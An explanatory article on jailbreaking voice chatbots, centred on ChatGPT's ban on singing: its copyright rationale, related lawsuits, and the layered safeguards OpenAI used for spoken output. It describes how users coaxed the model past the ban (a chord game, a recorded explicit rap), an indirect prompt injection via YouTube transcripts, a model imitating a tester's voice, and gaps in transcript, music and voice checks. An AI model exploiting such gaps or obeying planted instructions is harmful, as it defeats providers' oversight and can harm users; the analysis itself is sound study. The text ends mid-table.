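# Jailbreaking voice assistants: how people get spoken chatbots to sing and break other output rules

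## What is a voice chatbot, and what does it mean to jailbreak one?

A voice chatbot is a program that people talk to and that answers out loud. The best known is ChatGPT, from the company OpenAI. Google has a rival called Gemini Live. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Its voice mode is the part of the product in which the user speaks and hears a spoken reply. Like the typed version, voice mode has rules about what it may produce, and a few of them exist only because it has a voice.

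A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its rules or training forbid. Singing is a familiar example. In *ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that ChatGPT might refuse to sing "unless you jailbreak it". Futurism reported that another user jailbroke it that autumn by proposing a game in which he would play chords and ChatGPT would name songs that fit them. The chatbot was soon singing a Beatles song with him.

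The reason to forbid a chatbot to sing depends on how it produces sound. ChatGPT has gone through three voice designs, and the ban makes sense for only two of them.

### From reading aloud to singing

ChatGPT's first voice mode was a cascaded system, meaning a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser turned the user's words into text, a large language model (the kind of program that answers typed questions) wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. According to Sunny K S in *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*, it launched in September 2023, on phones and for paying customers only.

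The chain was slow. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports an average wait of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the language model and 5.4 seconds with the stronger GPT-4. The language model received only a transcript, which left out nearly everything about the sound, including the speaker's tone, background noise and any sign that a second person had joined in. The model could also output only text, so the chatbot couldn't laugh or sing.

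Suppose a user of such a system asks for a lullaby. The recogniser transcribes the request, and the language model, which handles only text, composes or recalls some lyrics. The synthesiser then reads them out in much the same voice it would use for a weather forecast, because an ordinary synthesiser is given words to pronounce but no tune. Unless the developer chooses to add a synthesiser designed for singing, the system can't sing, so a rule against singing would have no effect. Rules about the words still matter, since lyrics can be under copyright whether a machine sings them or reads them.

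GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, changed this. It is a speech-to-speech model, in which a single neural network takes in audio and produces audio, so it can pick up and control tone, accent and melody. It also replied much faster, in 320 milliseconds on average, which OpenAI likened to the pace of human conversation. The new range of sounds mattered more than the speed to anyone writing rules for the model. At the launch event, OpenAI's staff had it tell a bedtime story with more and more drama, then in a robotic voice, and finally finish in a singing voice.

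In September 2024, OpenAI opened Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), a product built on GPT-4o, to subscribers. Willison got it to play a California brown pelican that spoke only Spanish, with a thick Russian accent. The same flexibility could also produce sounds nobody had requested. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a document about the model's testing and risks, describes rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice. In one recording, the model bursts out with "No!" and continues in a voice much like the tester's.

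Chatbots didn't need a rule about singing until the speech-to-speech model arrived. OpenAI added one within months, instructing the model not to sing at all for the limited trial release of Advanced Voice Mode in the summer of 2024.

AVM still waited for the user to finish before it answered. It used silence to detect the end of a turn, so a pause for thought or street noise could make it start talking too early. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need to take turns. The term comes from telecommunications. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains it by comparing a telephone, on which both people can talk at once, with a walkie-talkie, on which they have to take turns.

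The French laboratory Kyutai released a full-duplex model called Moshi in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia later built PersonaPlex on it. OpenAI's version, GPT-Live, reached ChatGPT in July 2026. It processes incoming sound continuously while producing its own, and many times a second it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or use a tool. It passes harder questions to a separate background model (GPT-5.5 at launch) while keeping the conversation going.

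Full-duplex mostly adds control over when the model makes sounds. GPT-Live can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking, which no turn-based model can do. It can also get the timing badly wrong. In *Introducing GPT‑Live*, Willison (2026) recalls that a preview version kept interrupting him to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes. In one case, a question about where owls hide before dusk seems to have set it off. He found this behavior rude and reported it to OpenAI. The laughter broke no rule, but it shows how much has changed since the first voice mode, which could not laugh at all.

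GPT-Live is now ChatGPT's default voice. OpenAI gave paying users the full model and everyone else a smaller one (*GPT-Live System Card*, 2026), then updated both to GPT-Live-1.1 on 15 October (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The cascaded mode and AVM are still in the settings menu as Standard and Advanced, but OpenAI has announced that it will retire them on 11 December 2026. However, Advanced will continue to handle live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can, according to McNeal's *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (2026). On 30 November, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 still gave 11 December as the date and reported that users would be switched to the new model automatically (*ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え*, 2026).

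Cascaded systems will probably stay in use after they disappear from that menu. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which promotes a replacement for them, notes that companies have traditionally built telephone agents for bookings or customer service from the same three parts.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A provider has two main ways to make a model itself follow a rule. One is the system prompt, the instructions that the provider gives the model before the conversation starts and that the user normally doesn't see. AVM's ban on singing and humming was in its system prompt, according to a leaked copy that Futurism describes. Companies that build on OpenAI's models also write system prompts, and with GPT-Live they can use them to set an agent's tone, pace and conversational style.

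The other way is post-training. Developers first give a model like GPT-4o long, general training, which for GPT-4o used web pages, computer code, images, audio and video. They then post-train it, partly to teach it what to refuse. For example, OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o to turn down requests for copyrighted material. Post-training changes the model itself and takes much more work than rewriting a system prompt, which a provider can do in minutes.

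Neither method removes an ability. A model that can sing still can after its provider tells it not to, but it becomes less likely to do so in a given conversation. To jailbreak it, the user looks for a conversation in which the forbidden output becomes likely again. This may take no technical skill, as in the chord game, where the user needed only a musical instrument and a friendly suggestion.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. An early example involved VoxScript, an add-on that let ChatGPT summarise YouTube videos. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* points to a video with instructions planted at the end of its transcript. Anyone who asked for a summary of that video would feed those instructions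 to ChatGPT.

In the chord game, the user wanted the forbidden output and worked to get it. In the video case, a stranger wrote the instructions, which could have harmed a user who had only asked for a summary and might never have learned the instructions were there.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" and defines it by how developers build an application. In his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, the attack works by "concatenating untrusted user input with a trusted prompt", so the model receives an outsider's text and the developer's text together. If nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text, he doesn't consider it prompt injection. He named it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text typed into a form as a database command.

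Not everyone distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison (2024) was already complaining that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Pillar Security, a vendor in the field, observes that two standard catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This makes some sense, since both attacks work through carefully chosen input. But it is less helpful for choosing a defence, because defending against jailbreaks means considering what a provider's own users might try, while defending against injection means protecting those users from third parties.

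A chatbot has more trouble telling who is giving it instructions by voice than by text, because a microphone picks up other people in the room and the television, while a typed message comes through the user's keyboard. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns that GPT-Live may respond when people are speaking to one another and not to it. GPT-Live can also operate apps that the user has connected, so a stray voice could in principle request an action with consequences. When an action needs approval, the user has to give it on the screen, not by voice. OpenAI gives no reason for this on the page, but one effect is that a voice from the radio cannot approve anything.

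### What is said and how it sounds

A voice chatbot's content rules limit what it says. For example, it should not explain how to carry out a crime, since the explanation would be just as useful to a criminal in writing. Most of these rules carry over from the typed chatbot. Other rules limit how the chatbot sounds, including whether it can sing or use another person's voice. A provider may also restrict accents, although AVM evidently allowed a Russian accent for a pelican character.

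A written transcript is a good way to tell content rules from sound rules. A breach of a content rule shows in the transcript, while a breach of a sound rule can be detected only from the recording. OpenAI split its own testing of GPT-4o in roughly this way. According to the system card, evaluators scored only the text of the model's spoken answers, except where they had to judge the audio directly, such as when checking whether the model had strayed from its assigned voice.

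The two kinds of rule carry different stakes. A chatbot that hums a pop song when it shouldn't may cause its maker some copyright trouble, but one that gives instructions for a serious crime could get somebody hurt. Success in breaking one kind of rule is also weak evidence about the other, since a provider may have spent years post-training its models to refuse to help with crime but banned singing with a single line in a system prompt.

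A single performance can break both the rules about what a chatbot says and the rules about how it sounds. In September 2024 a user known as Pliny the Liberator posted a recording of ChatGPT performing "WAP", a sexually explicit rap song by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion. In a list quoted by Futurism, the poster said this required swearing, copyrighted lyrics, singing, moaning, sound effects and the impersonation of a public figure. A transcript would show the first two but give little or no hint of the rest. It also wouldn't convey the accent, which Futurism heard as a crude attempt at a Black one.

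A few rules fall between the two. A transcript would reveal erotic speech, so a restriction on it is a content rule. But OpenAI made that rule stricter in GPT-4o's voice mode on the ground that such material may be "more evocative or harmful" when spoken than in text.

Audio input can also call for a new content rule. A model that takes in audio directly might recognise a speaker by voice, which could expose a private person who never agreed to be identified. OpenAI therefore post-trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices but still recognise famous quotations. The model should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln even when a stranger recites it in a recording, but decline to name a celebrity who is recorded saying something unremarkable. The original cascaded voice mode did not need this rule because its language model never received the speaker's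 voice.

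## Why was ChatGPT told not to sing when some rivals could?

OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's singing before banning it. At the May 2024 launch, GPT-4o sang the end of its bedtime story, and three days later the American radio network NPR introduced it as a chatbot that could "talk and laugh and even sing". In *OpenAI releases latest ChatGPT*, NPR's correspondent, Allyn, focused more on the laughter and the flirting, which reminded many people of the film *Her*. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him to expect the new voice in the coming weeks.

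By August a small group of testers had Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), which OpenAI had instructed to "not sing at all". The ban was still in place when subscribers got AVM that autumn. *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, a review on the technology site Beebom, describes asking for a lullaby like the one in the May demonstration. ChatGPT replied, "I can't sing or hum." When asked for an opera and a rhyme, it answered, "I can't produce music."

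Saying that ChatGPT "can't" sing was misleading, as the chord game soon showed. The same reviewer had ChatGPT add whispers, laughter and growling to a children's story, speak with Scottish and Indian accents, and count to 50 extremely fast and then slowly.

### The reason OpenAI gave

The only reason OpenAI gives for telling ChatGPT not to sing is copyright. The GPT-4o system card lists the instruction under the heading "Generating copyrighted content". Under the same heading, OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations, and built new ones to block music. It also says it tested whether GPT-4o would repeat content from its training data, but gives no results.

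OpenAI also seems to have meant the ban as a stopgap. The passage appears in a list of risks for which OpenAI calls its countermeasures "nascent or still in development". There, OpenAI ties the singing instruction to the limited trial and promises to refine the measures over time. But the ban was still in the leaked system prompt for the later release.

Willison wrote on the day of the system card's release that OpenAI wanted to avoid "replicas of the copyrighted audio content it was trained on". This is a sensible guess, given the test for repeated training data, but it is more specific than anything OpenAI said. OpenAI did not say whether it was worried about recordings, melodies or lyrics, and its description of the training data mentions audio but not songs. The Beebom reviewer also suspected copyright, but called the company's reasons "unclear to me".

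Lawsuits may also have been a reason for the ban, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Three music publishers sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics in October 2023, seven months before GPT-4o sang on stage. OpenAI's lawyers probably knew about the suit, but OpenAI didn't mention any lawsuit when it explained the ban.

### A song and its recording

To see what OpenAI had to worry about, it helps to know that a recorded song usually comes with two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and the words, and normally belongs to the songwriters or their publisher. The other covers one particular recording of it and normally belongs to a record company. (Countries differ on the details. American law treats a song's words and music as a single musical work, while German law protects the words separately, as a work of language.)

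A band that plays Beatles songs in a bar copies no recording, so the record company has no complaint. But the band does use the compositions, which is why bars pay licence fees to societies that collect money for songwriters.

A singing chatbot is in much the same position as the band. If it sings "Yesterday" in its own synthetic voice, it hasn't copied the Beatles' recording, and American copyright law lets people make new recordings that merely sound like an old one. (Imitating a famous singer's voice can break other laws.) But copyright still protects the melody and the words, so a chatbot could get its maker into trouble by just humming the tune or reading out the lyrics.

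OpenAI couldn't have solved its problem just by preventing GPT-4o from replaying audio from its training data, because a model can infringe the copyright in a composition without reproducing any recording. Willison's talk of replicas is a little too narrow for the same reason.

Even when a voice assistant sings to one person in private, a court may treat the song as public because the company offers it to anyone who asks. In a 2026 case about an AI music generator, a Munich court held that making songs available to a potentially large audience counts as communicating them to the public, even if the evidence shows only that people could have accessed them.

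### The Munich judgments

The same court had already ruled against OpenAI in a case also brought by GEMA, the German society that collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers. That judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), dates from 11 November and concerns the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and a children's Christmas song about a bakery.

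GEMA's lawyers had typed simple questions into ChatGPT, such as what the words of a given song were or how its chorus went. In a further round, they asked for the guitar chords, and then for the words if ChatGPT had supplied only chords. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off so that the answers had to come from the model itself. ChatGPT produced somewhat altered versions of the lyrics. The custom chatbots' instructions described them as experts who knew every song lyric, which is less neutral than a bare question, but the court still considered the prompts simple.

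The Munich Regional Court ruled that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though the words were stored only as numbers spread across the models' parameters. It found that showing the lyrics to users was a further infringement. OpenAI had hoped to rely on an exception in European law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court accepted this exception for assembling the training data but not for training the model.

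This case was only about text. GEMA's lawyers typed their questions and submitted screenshots of the written answers, which a ban on singing would not have prevented. The judgment does have some bearing on voice mode, because the court found that GPT-4o, which was also the model behind AVM, contained the words of these songs. The court had no reason to consider whether the model also contained their melodies.

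Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, expected the commercial damage to OpenAI to be manageable but called the ruling a significant setback for companies that run generative AI. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, both sides had suggested referring the questions of European law to the EU's highest court. The regional court declined, but MME thinks the case could still end up there.

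GEMA's second case, against Suno, did involve sound. Suno is an American company whose program turns a typed request into a finished song. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The recordings were not part of the claim, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), so the case illustrates the difference between a song and its recording.

According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, the title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. The songs Suno produced largely matched the originals in all three, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, and on 31 July 2026 the court agreed that the originals were recognisable. Since the melody wasn't in the prompts, it must have come from Suno's model.

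The judgment doesn't establish how often this happens. GEMA entered the same request 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5", and then chose the most striking result for each song. GEMA maintained that its other attempts had also produced infringing songs. Suno had also trained its model on millions of complete recordings to make music, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o for conversation, so the case doesn't show what GPT-4o would have sung. It does show that OpenAI's concern had a real basis, although this judgment isn't final either.

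### The American lyrics cases

Much of the American litigation over lyrics targets Anthropic. Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, counts five music-copyright suits against the company. Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO filed the first in October 2023, over about 500 songs, and another in January 2026, over more than 20,000 works. BMG and Round Hill Music also sued in 2026, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell had done so by the beginning of September.

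The 2023 case has gone furthest. The publishers want the judge, Eumi Lee, to find infringement without a trial, while Anthropic wants her to find fair use, according to *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* from ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Fair use is an American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

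Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day. The publishers' lawyer told her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, and argued that machine-made material could crowd the market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatened demand for the songs they own. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the publishers had identified no specific market harm, and that the training served to create new content.

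Lee's remarks make the outcome hard to predict. On 21 October, she seemed receptive to Anthropic and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing nine days later, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

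On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive in the bigger suit, which concerns 20,000 songs. The judge allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Both of these cases are about written lyrics. The Sony and Warner Chappell complaint also mentions sheet music, which records a melody, but it concerns what Anthropic copied to train Claude and what Claude can write out. Hong describes no claim in it about Claude singing. American courts could settle all of this without deciding how the law treats a chatbot that hums a tune.

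The argument in these cases over who is to blame for the output matters a good deal for jailbreaks. Anthropic says that users, rather than the company, cause any lyrics that Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Suno argued similarly in Munich that GEMA had written complex prompts designed to infringe, but the court found the prompts simple and rejected the argument. In the OpenAI case, however, LG München I had accepted that responsibility can pass from the company to a user who provokes the output.

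This might give a provider another reason to ban singing altogether. If a chatbot refuses every plain request for a song and sings only when a user gets around the refusal, its maker has a better case that the user provoked the song. This is speculation, however. OpenAI has not given it as a reason, and neither Munich case involved a chatbot that a user had coaxed past a ban.

### Was the ban too broad?

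The obvious complaint about OpenAI's rule is that it banned singing when the problem was copyright. Brahms published his famous lullaby in 1868 and died in 1897, so it is out of copyright, and no publisher could object if a parent asked ChatGPT to sing it. Most traditional nursery rhymes and much opera are also out of copyright. The Beebom reviewer didn't ask for a particular song, so ChatGPT could have chosen one of these or made one up.

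Made-up songs are the other large group. A user might want ChatGPT to sing a few lines they wrote for a child's birthday, or a language teacher might want a silly tune to help a class remember irregular verbs. If the words and melody are both new, there is no existing composition to infringe, but the ban still covered these songs, along with humming.

ChatGPT applied OpenAI's rule correctly when it refused to sing the lullaby, so any fault was in the rule. This differs from over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the rules allow.

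The ban also did little about lyrics, which have caused OpenAI more legal trouble so far than any other part of a song, because a chatbot that may not sing can still recite them. OpenAI left that problem mainly to GPT-4o's training. The singing ban added protection for melodies, but only by forbidding all of them, whether or not anyone owned them.

The best defence of OpenAI's rule is that recognising a protected melody while a chatbot is singing it is much harder than stopping it from singing. A provider can check lyrics fairly easily by transcribing the speech and comparing the text with known songs. But a transcript doesn't contain the melody, so the provider also has to analyse the audio.

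The checker would have to recognise a composition from the chatbot's new performance of it, perhaps in another key, at another speed and with a few wrong notes. Most programs that identify a song playing in a café can't do this, because they match one particular recording. The checker would also have to work quickly. A second of speech may be enough to detect the wrong voice, but a melody takes several notes to become recognisable, and by then the user has already heard them.

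Even if the checker identifies the melody correctly, it still has to determine whether anyone owns it, which can depend on the country and on who wrote which part. People get this wrong too. Warner/Chappell collected royalties on "Happy Birthday to You" for decades before an American judge ruled in 2015 that it had no valid copyright in the words. A song that merely resembles another can also raise questions that lawyers argue about for years.

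A provider also can't rely on an instruction to sing only new songs. Suno's model produced old melodies that nobody had typed in. GEMA's staff had entered the original titles and lyrics, which is different from asking for a new song about irregular verbs, so the example is limited evidence. Still, a model can't reliably detect whether a tune it is generating is one it has memorised. LG München I noted that researchers had found no complete solution for memorised output even in text.

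A total ban on singing is simpler because the instruction fits in a few words, and a filter that only has to detect music is easier to build than one that must also identify the song.

This reply seems good enough for the trial in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI was releasing a new kind of product to a small group and a few weeks without singing did little harm. It gets weaker the longer the ban lasts. It also doesn't fully explain why the ban covered songs that are plainly out of copyright, such as those by Brahms. OpenAI could have permitted a few dozen of these. The model might sometimes have sung others too, but it sometimes broke the total ban as well.

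The publishers would not agree that new songs are harmless. Their argument about 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics concerns original material, which they say competes with songs by people. If Lee accepts this argument, a chatbot that sings only new songs might not be safe either. OpenAI can hardly have had that hearing in mind in 2024, but it suggests that the line between permitted and forbidden songs is less clear than the critics assume.

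Providers also have a reason not to block only certain songs, because a list of blocked songs is a record of what they think the chatbot might sing. In October 2025 Lee let all of the publishers' claims in the 2023 case go forward, having earlier dismissed most of them. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* reports that she took Anthropic's safeguards against copyrighted lyrics as a sign that the company knew users were generating them. She was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, not whether Anthropic had infringed copyright.

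### Products that did sing

Other companies had the same problem only if their products could sing, and Google's Gemini Live apparently couldn't in the autumn of 2024. When Beebom tested it against ChatGPT, it failed to count faster on request. The reviewer's explanation was that Gemini Live generated text and read it aloud through an ordinary speech engine. If so, it was a cascaded system, and the fact that it didn't sing then isn't evidence of how Google weighed the copyright risk.

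Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a better comparison. It got a new real-time voice model in January 2025, about half a year after ChatGPT's ban began. The day after the release, gujiakai (2025) wrote in *Songs Doubao Real-Time Voice Can Sing On-Pitch* that the singing demonstration had amazed him. He looked for songs that Doubao could sing in tune and published a collection with clips of 13 Chinese songs.

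This blog post is by a graduate student who calls himself a Doubao fanboy and was looking for successes, so it doesn't establish how well Doubao sings in general. Its title also suggests that some songs went off-key. But the post is enough to show that a rival's voice chatbot was singing to an ordinary user while ChatGPT was still supposed to refuse. By early 2025, then, a ban on singing was a company's decision rather than a technical necessity.

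ByteDance's reasons for deciding differently are less clear. The post does not mention who owned the songs or whether ByteDance had paid for them. ByteDance may have had licences, judged the legal risk to be smaller in China, or accepted the risk, so one can't conclude that it had found a way OpenAI had missed to tell protected melodies from unprotected ones.

Suno went further than either of them and built its whole business on singing. It let people make ten songs a day for free, sold subscriptions to those who wanted more, and trained on other people's music without paying for it. Simmons & Simmons report that Suno announced a licensing deal with the music company BMG within three weeks of losing in court in Munich, and that GEMA had just started to offer licensed collections of music for training AI. A chatbot maker could try to buy permission in the same way, and copyright would then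 no longer be much of a reason to refuse any song the licence covered.

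## How are limits on spoken output enforced?

A provider that forbids its chatbot to sing or imitate a stranger's voice still has to restrain a model that can do both. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, describes how the company tried to do this for Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). The card is now historical, since GPT-Live has replaced AVM as ChatGPT's default voice, but it describes each method and gives figures for some of them.

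OpenAI used five layers to limit GPT-4o's spoken output. Post-training and the system prompt make the model less likely to produce forbidden output. The other three are separate programs that can block it: a moderation program that checks transcripts, a filter that detects music, and a classifier that detects when the chatbot stops using the right voice. OpenAI had also removed some harmful material from the data for GPT-4o's general training, but it says most of the effective safety work happens later, because filtering data can't deal with harms that depend on context.

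### Training and instructions

Because the model receives the sound of the user's voice as well as the words and the earlier conversation, a trained refusal can depend on details that a transcript leaves out. OpenAI found that refusals it had taught GPT-4o in text mostly carried over to speech.

The developers also used post-training to set the chatbot's own voice. The system prompt contained a sample of a preset voice, which OpenAI had created with an actor. The developers trained GPT-4o on ideal answers spoken in that voice, so that it would learn to use whichever voice the system prompt supplied.

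OpenAI published scores for an early version and the released version of GPT-4o on a few of the trained refusals. When asked to identify someone by voice, the early version correctly refused 83% of the time and the released version 98%. The model should still attribute famous quotations, and its score on those requests rose from 70% to 83%. In a related test, the model had to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence but could say, with some hedging, that an accent sounded British. It handled 84% of these requests correctly, up from 60%. OpenAI gives no such figure for requests to sing.

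Even when a limit fails only 2% of the time, a user who gets a refusal can ask again and may eventually succeed. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 35 attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse the same wording again. But a determined user will also change the wording, and a fixed set of test questions doesn't measure how well the limit holds up against that.

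The system prompt, which contained the ban on singing, is a weak safeguard because it is only another input. The model processes the provider's instructions together with the voice sample and the user's speech, and the system prompt cannot check whether the output followed those instructions.

This may explain the "No!" recording, in which GPT-4o switched to the tester's voice. The tester's speech is also a voice sample, and the model may have continued that sample instead of the intended one. OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

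### What a transcript leaves out

To moderate Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI transcribed the speech and ran its existing text moderation classifier on the transcript, so it didn't have to build a new classifier for audio.

For content that OpenAI also forbids in writing, such as instructions for a crime, the moderation classifier read transcripts of both the user's and the model's words, and blocked the answer in certain severe categories. For erotic and violent speech, the system card mentions only a check of the user's words, which blocked the answer if the request contained such language. By this description, a blandly worded request wouldn't have triggered the erotic-speech check even if the answer became erotic. The model's training or the check for severe categories might still have stopped the answer.

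A larger gap is that a plain transcript records only words. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to say the words of "Happy Birthday" and then to sing them. OpenAI's instruction allowed the reading and forbade the singing, but both produce the same transcript, so a classifier that receives only this text has to pass both or block both. A transcriber could add the word "singing" in brackets, as subtitles for deaf viewers often do, but it would have to recognise singing from the sound, and the classifier would only act on the label.

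Wordless sounds are even harder to catch from a transcript. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Can Finish Thoughts, Imitate Voices Without Permission* lists erotic moans, violent screams and gunshots among the noises at issue with GPT-4o. A moan might appear in a transcript as "mm" or not at all. OpenAI mostly scored transcripts in its own tests, and it acknowledges that they leave out sound effects, background noise and a change to the wrong voice.

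Transcripts can also get the words wrong. In a cascaded system, the language model and the moderation program can work from the same text, so if the recogniser mishears a request, both get the same error. AVM's model took in the audio directly, so it could understand a sentence that the transcriber had garbled or missed. Nerds Chalk's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode Review* reports that some requests were missing from the transcript even though ChatGPT had answered them appropriately.

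Transcripts could also leave out things the chatbot said. In *Losing the plot*, 0x4d44 describes using AVM to practise Spanish on morning walks. ChatGPT made up short stories and asked questions about them, but it sometimes inserted an unrelated sentence. These sentences led the blogger to get answers wrong, but they were missing from the transcript when the blogger checked it at home.

These transcripts came from the chat history, and OpenAI may have moderated a different version. But if that version had similar gaps, the moderation program would have missed some speech. OpenAI still warns on its help page that voice transcripts "are not verbatim records".

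OpenAI also scans transcripts of the speech produced by its video generator, Sora 2, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. This is reasonable for rules about words, since most of what matters is in the text.

### Detecting music

OpenAI built separate filters to "detect and block outputs containing music". Unlike transcript moderation, these check only the model's output, so a radio playing near the user shouldn't set them off. The system card doesn't explain how the filters recognise music or how often they succeed.

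The hard part is probably deciding where speech ends and music begins. A few bars of piano are easy to classify, but an unaccompanied voice is harder because ordinary speech also has pitch and rhythm. Someone reading a nursery rhyme aloud will often drift into a chant, and rap can have a strong beat with hardly any melody. A filter strict enough to stop all humming might also cut off a poem, and a more lenient one would let some quiet singing through.

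ChatGPT's Beatles duet in the chord game suggests that the filter let singing through, if OpenAI was still using it that autumn. The filter may also have let through instrumental music, which ought to be easier to detect. When OpenAI updated AVM in June 2025, it warned that users might in rare cases hear unintended sounds, including fake advertisements and random background music, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Voice just got a huge upgrade*. These users hadn't asked for music or tried to get around a filter. Either OpenAI had relaxed the filter by then or the filter was missing some fairly obvious cases.

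OpenAI also checks requests to Sora 2, blocking prompts meant to imitate living artists or existing works, according to Digital Watch. This check doesn't require recognising a melody, but it can't catch a familiar tune that the model adds in response to an innocent request.

### Checking the voice during speech

The remaining layer is an output classifier that compares the voice in the model's audio with the preset the user chose, and blocks the output if they don't match. Like the music filter, it doesn't check the user's side of the conversation, so the user can talk in any voice or hand the phone to somebody else without breaking the rule.

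Willison (2024), in *8th August 2024*, inferred from these precautions that the underlying model could produce "almost any voice imaginable" and that OpenAI had restricted this ability. The classifier is a large part of that restriction. Post-training and the voice sample encourage GPT-4o to stay in one voice, but the classifier can act when they fail, and users can't disable it with a prompt because it doesn't take instructions from the conversation.

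The classifier also tests only who seems to be speaking, not what they say, so dangerous advice in the approved voice would pass, and a song might too. It has to tolerate a lot of variation, because AVM could whisper, growl and put on a Russian accent while keeping its preset voice. This tolerance could let a celebrity impression through, since listeners often recognise an impression by its accent and catchphrases, even when the performer's voice is nothing like the original.

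OpenAI ran the classifier "in a streaming fashion", checking the audio while the model was still generating it. This is much better than waiting for the end of an answer, but the classifier still needs some audio before it can classify a voice. If the system plays the audio immediately, the user hears the start of a violation before the system blocks it.

The provider could delay playback so that audio is checked before the user hears it, but quick replies were one of AVM's main attractions. Holding back one second of audio would have raised GPT-4o's average response time from about a third of a second to 1.3 seconds. OpenAI doesn't say how long it delayed playback, if at all. 0x4d44 noticed that the transcript of an interrupted answer contained more text than ChatGPT had spoken, which suggests that the system had prepared some of the answer in advance. If so, the checks may have had a little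 time to run before the audio played.

Transcript checks have a similar timing problem, since the first half of a sentence can be misleading. "How do I kill" might continue with "the weeds in my lawn". Full-duplex conversation complicates this because the user and the model can talk over each other. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still require separate user and assistant messages. For GPT-Live, a server therefore uses partial transcripts and speech timing to divide the continuous conversation into messages.

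The newest message is provisional, and its text, timing and speaker may change as more sound comes in. A check that acts on this early version risks blocking the question about weeds, while one that waits for the final version lets the chatbot say more of its answer. A rule like AVM's check for erotic speech, which applied to the user's words, would also work badly if the server attributed those words to the chatbot. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live's safeguards can steer an answer as well as cut it off, so the company can respond less abruptly than before.

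### How often is a block right?

OpenAI published separate accuracy figures for only one of AVM's three blocking programs, the voice classifier. In the English test, the classifier caught every real violation (a recall of 1.0), and 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96).

The 4% is the share of the classifier's alarms that were false, not the share of innocent conversations it blocked. The latter depends on how many of the test conversations were violations, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. If, for example, 100 out of 200 conversations were violations, the classifier would correctly flag all 100. Those would be 96% of about 104.2 alarms, so it would also flag about 4.2 of the 100 innocent conversations.

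Violations are presumably much less common in everyday use than in a test designed to include them. OpenAI describes unintended imitation of users as rare. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 conversations if one in 1,000 contained a wrong voice and the classifier still flagged every violation and about 4.2% of innocent conversations.

| | Half are violations | 1 in 1,000 is a violation |
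|---|---|---|
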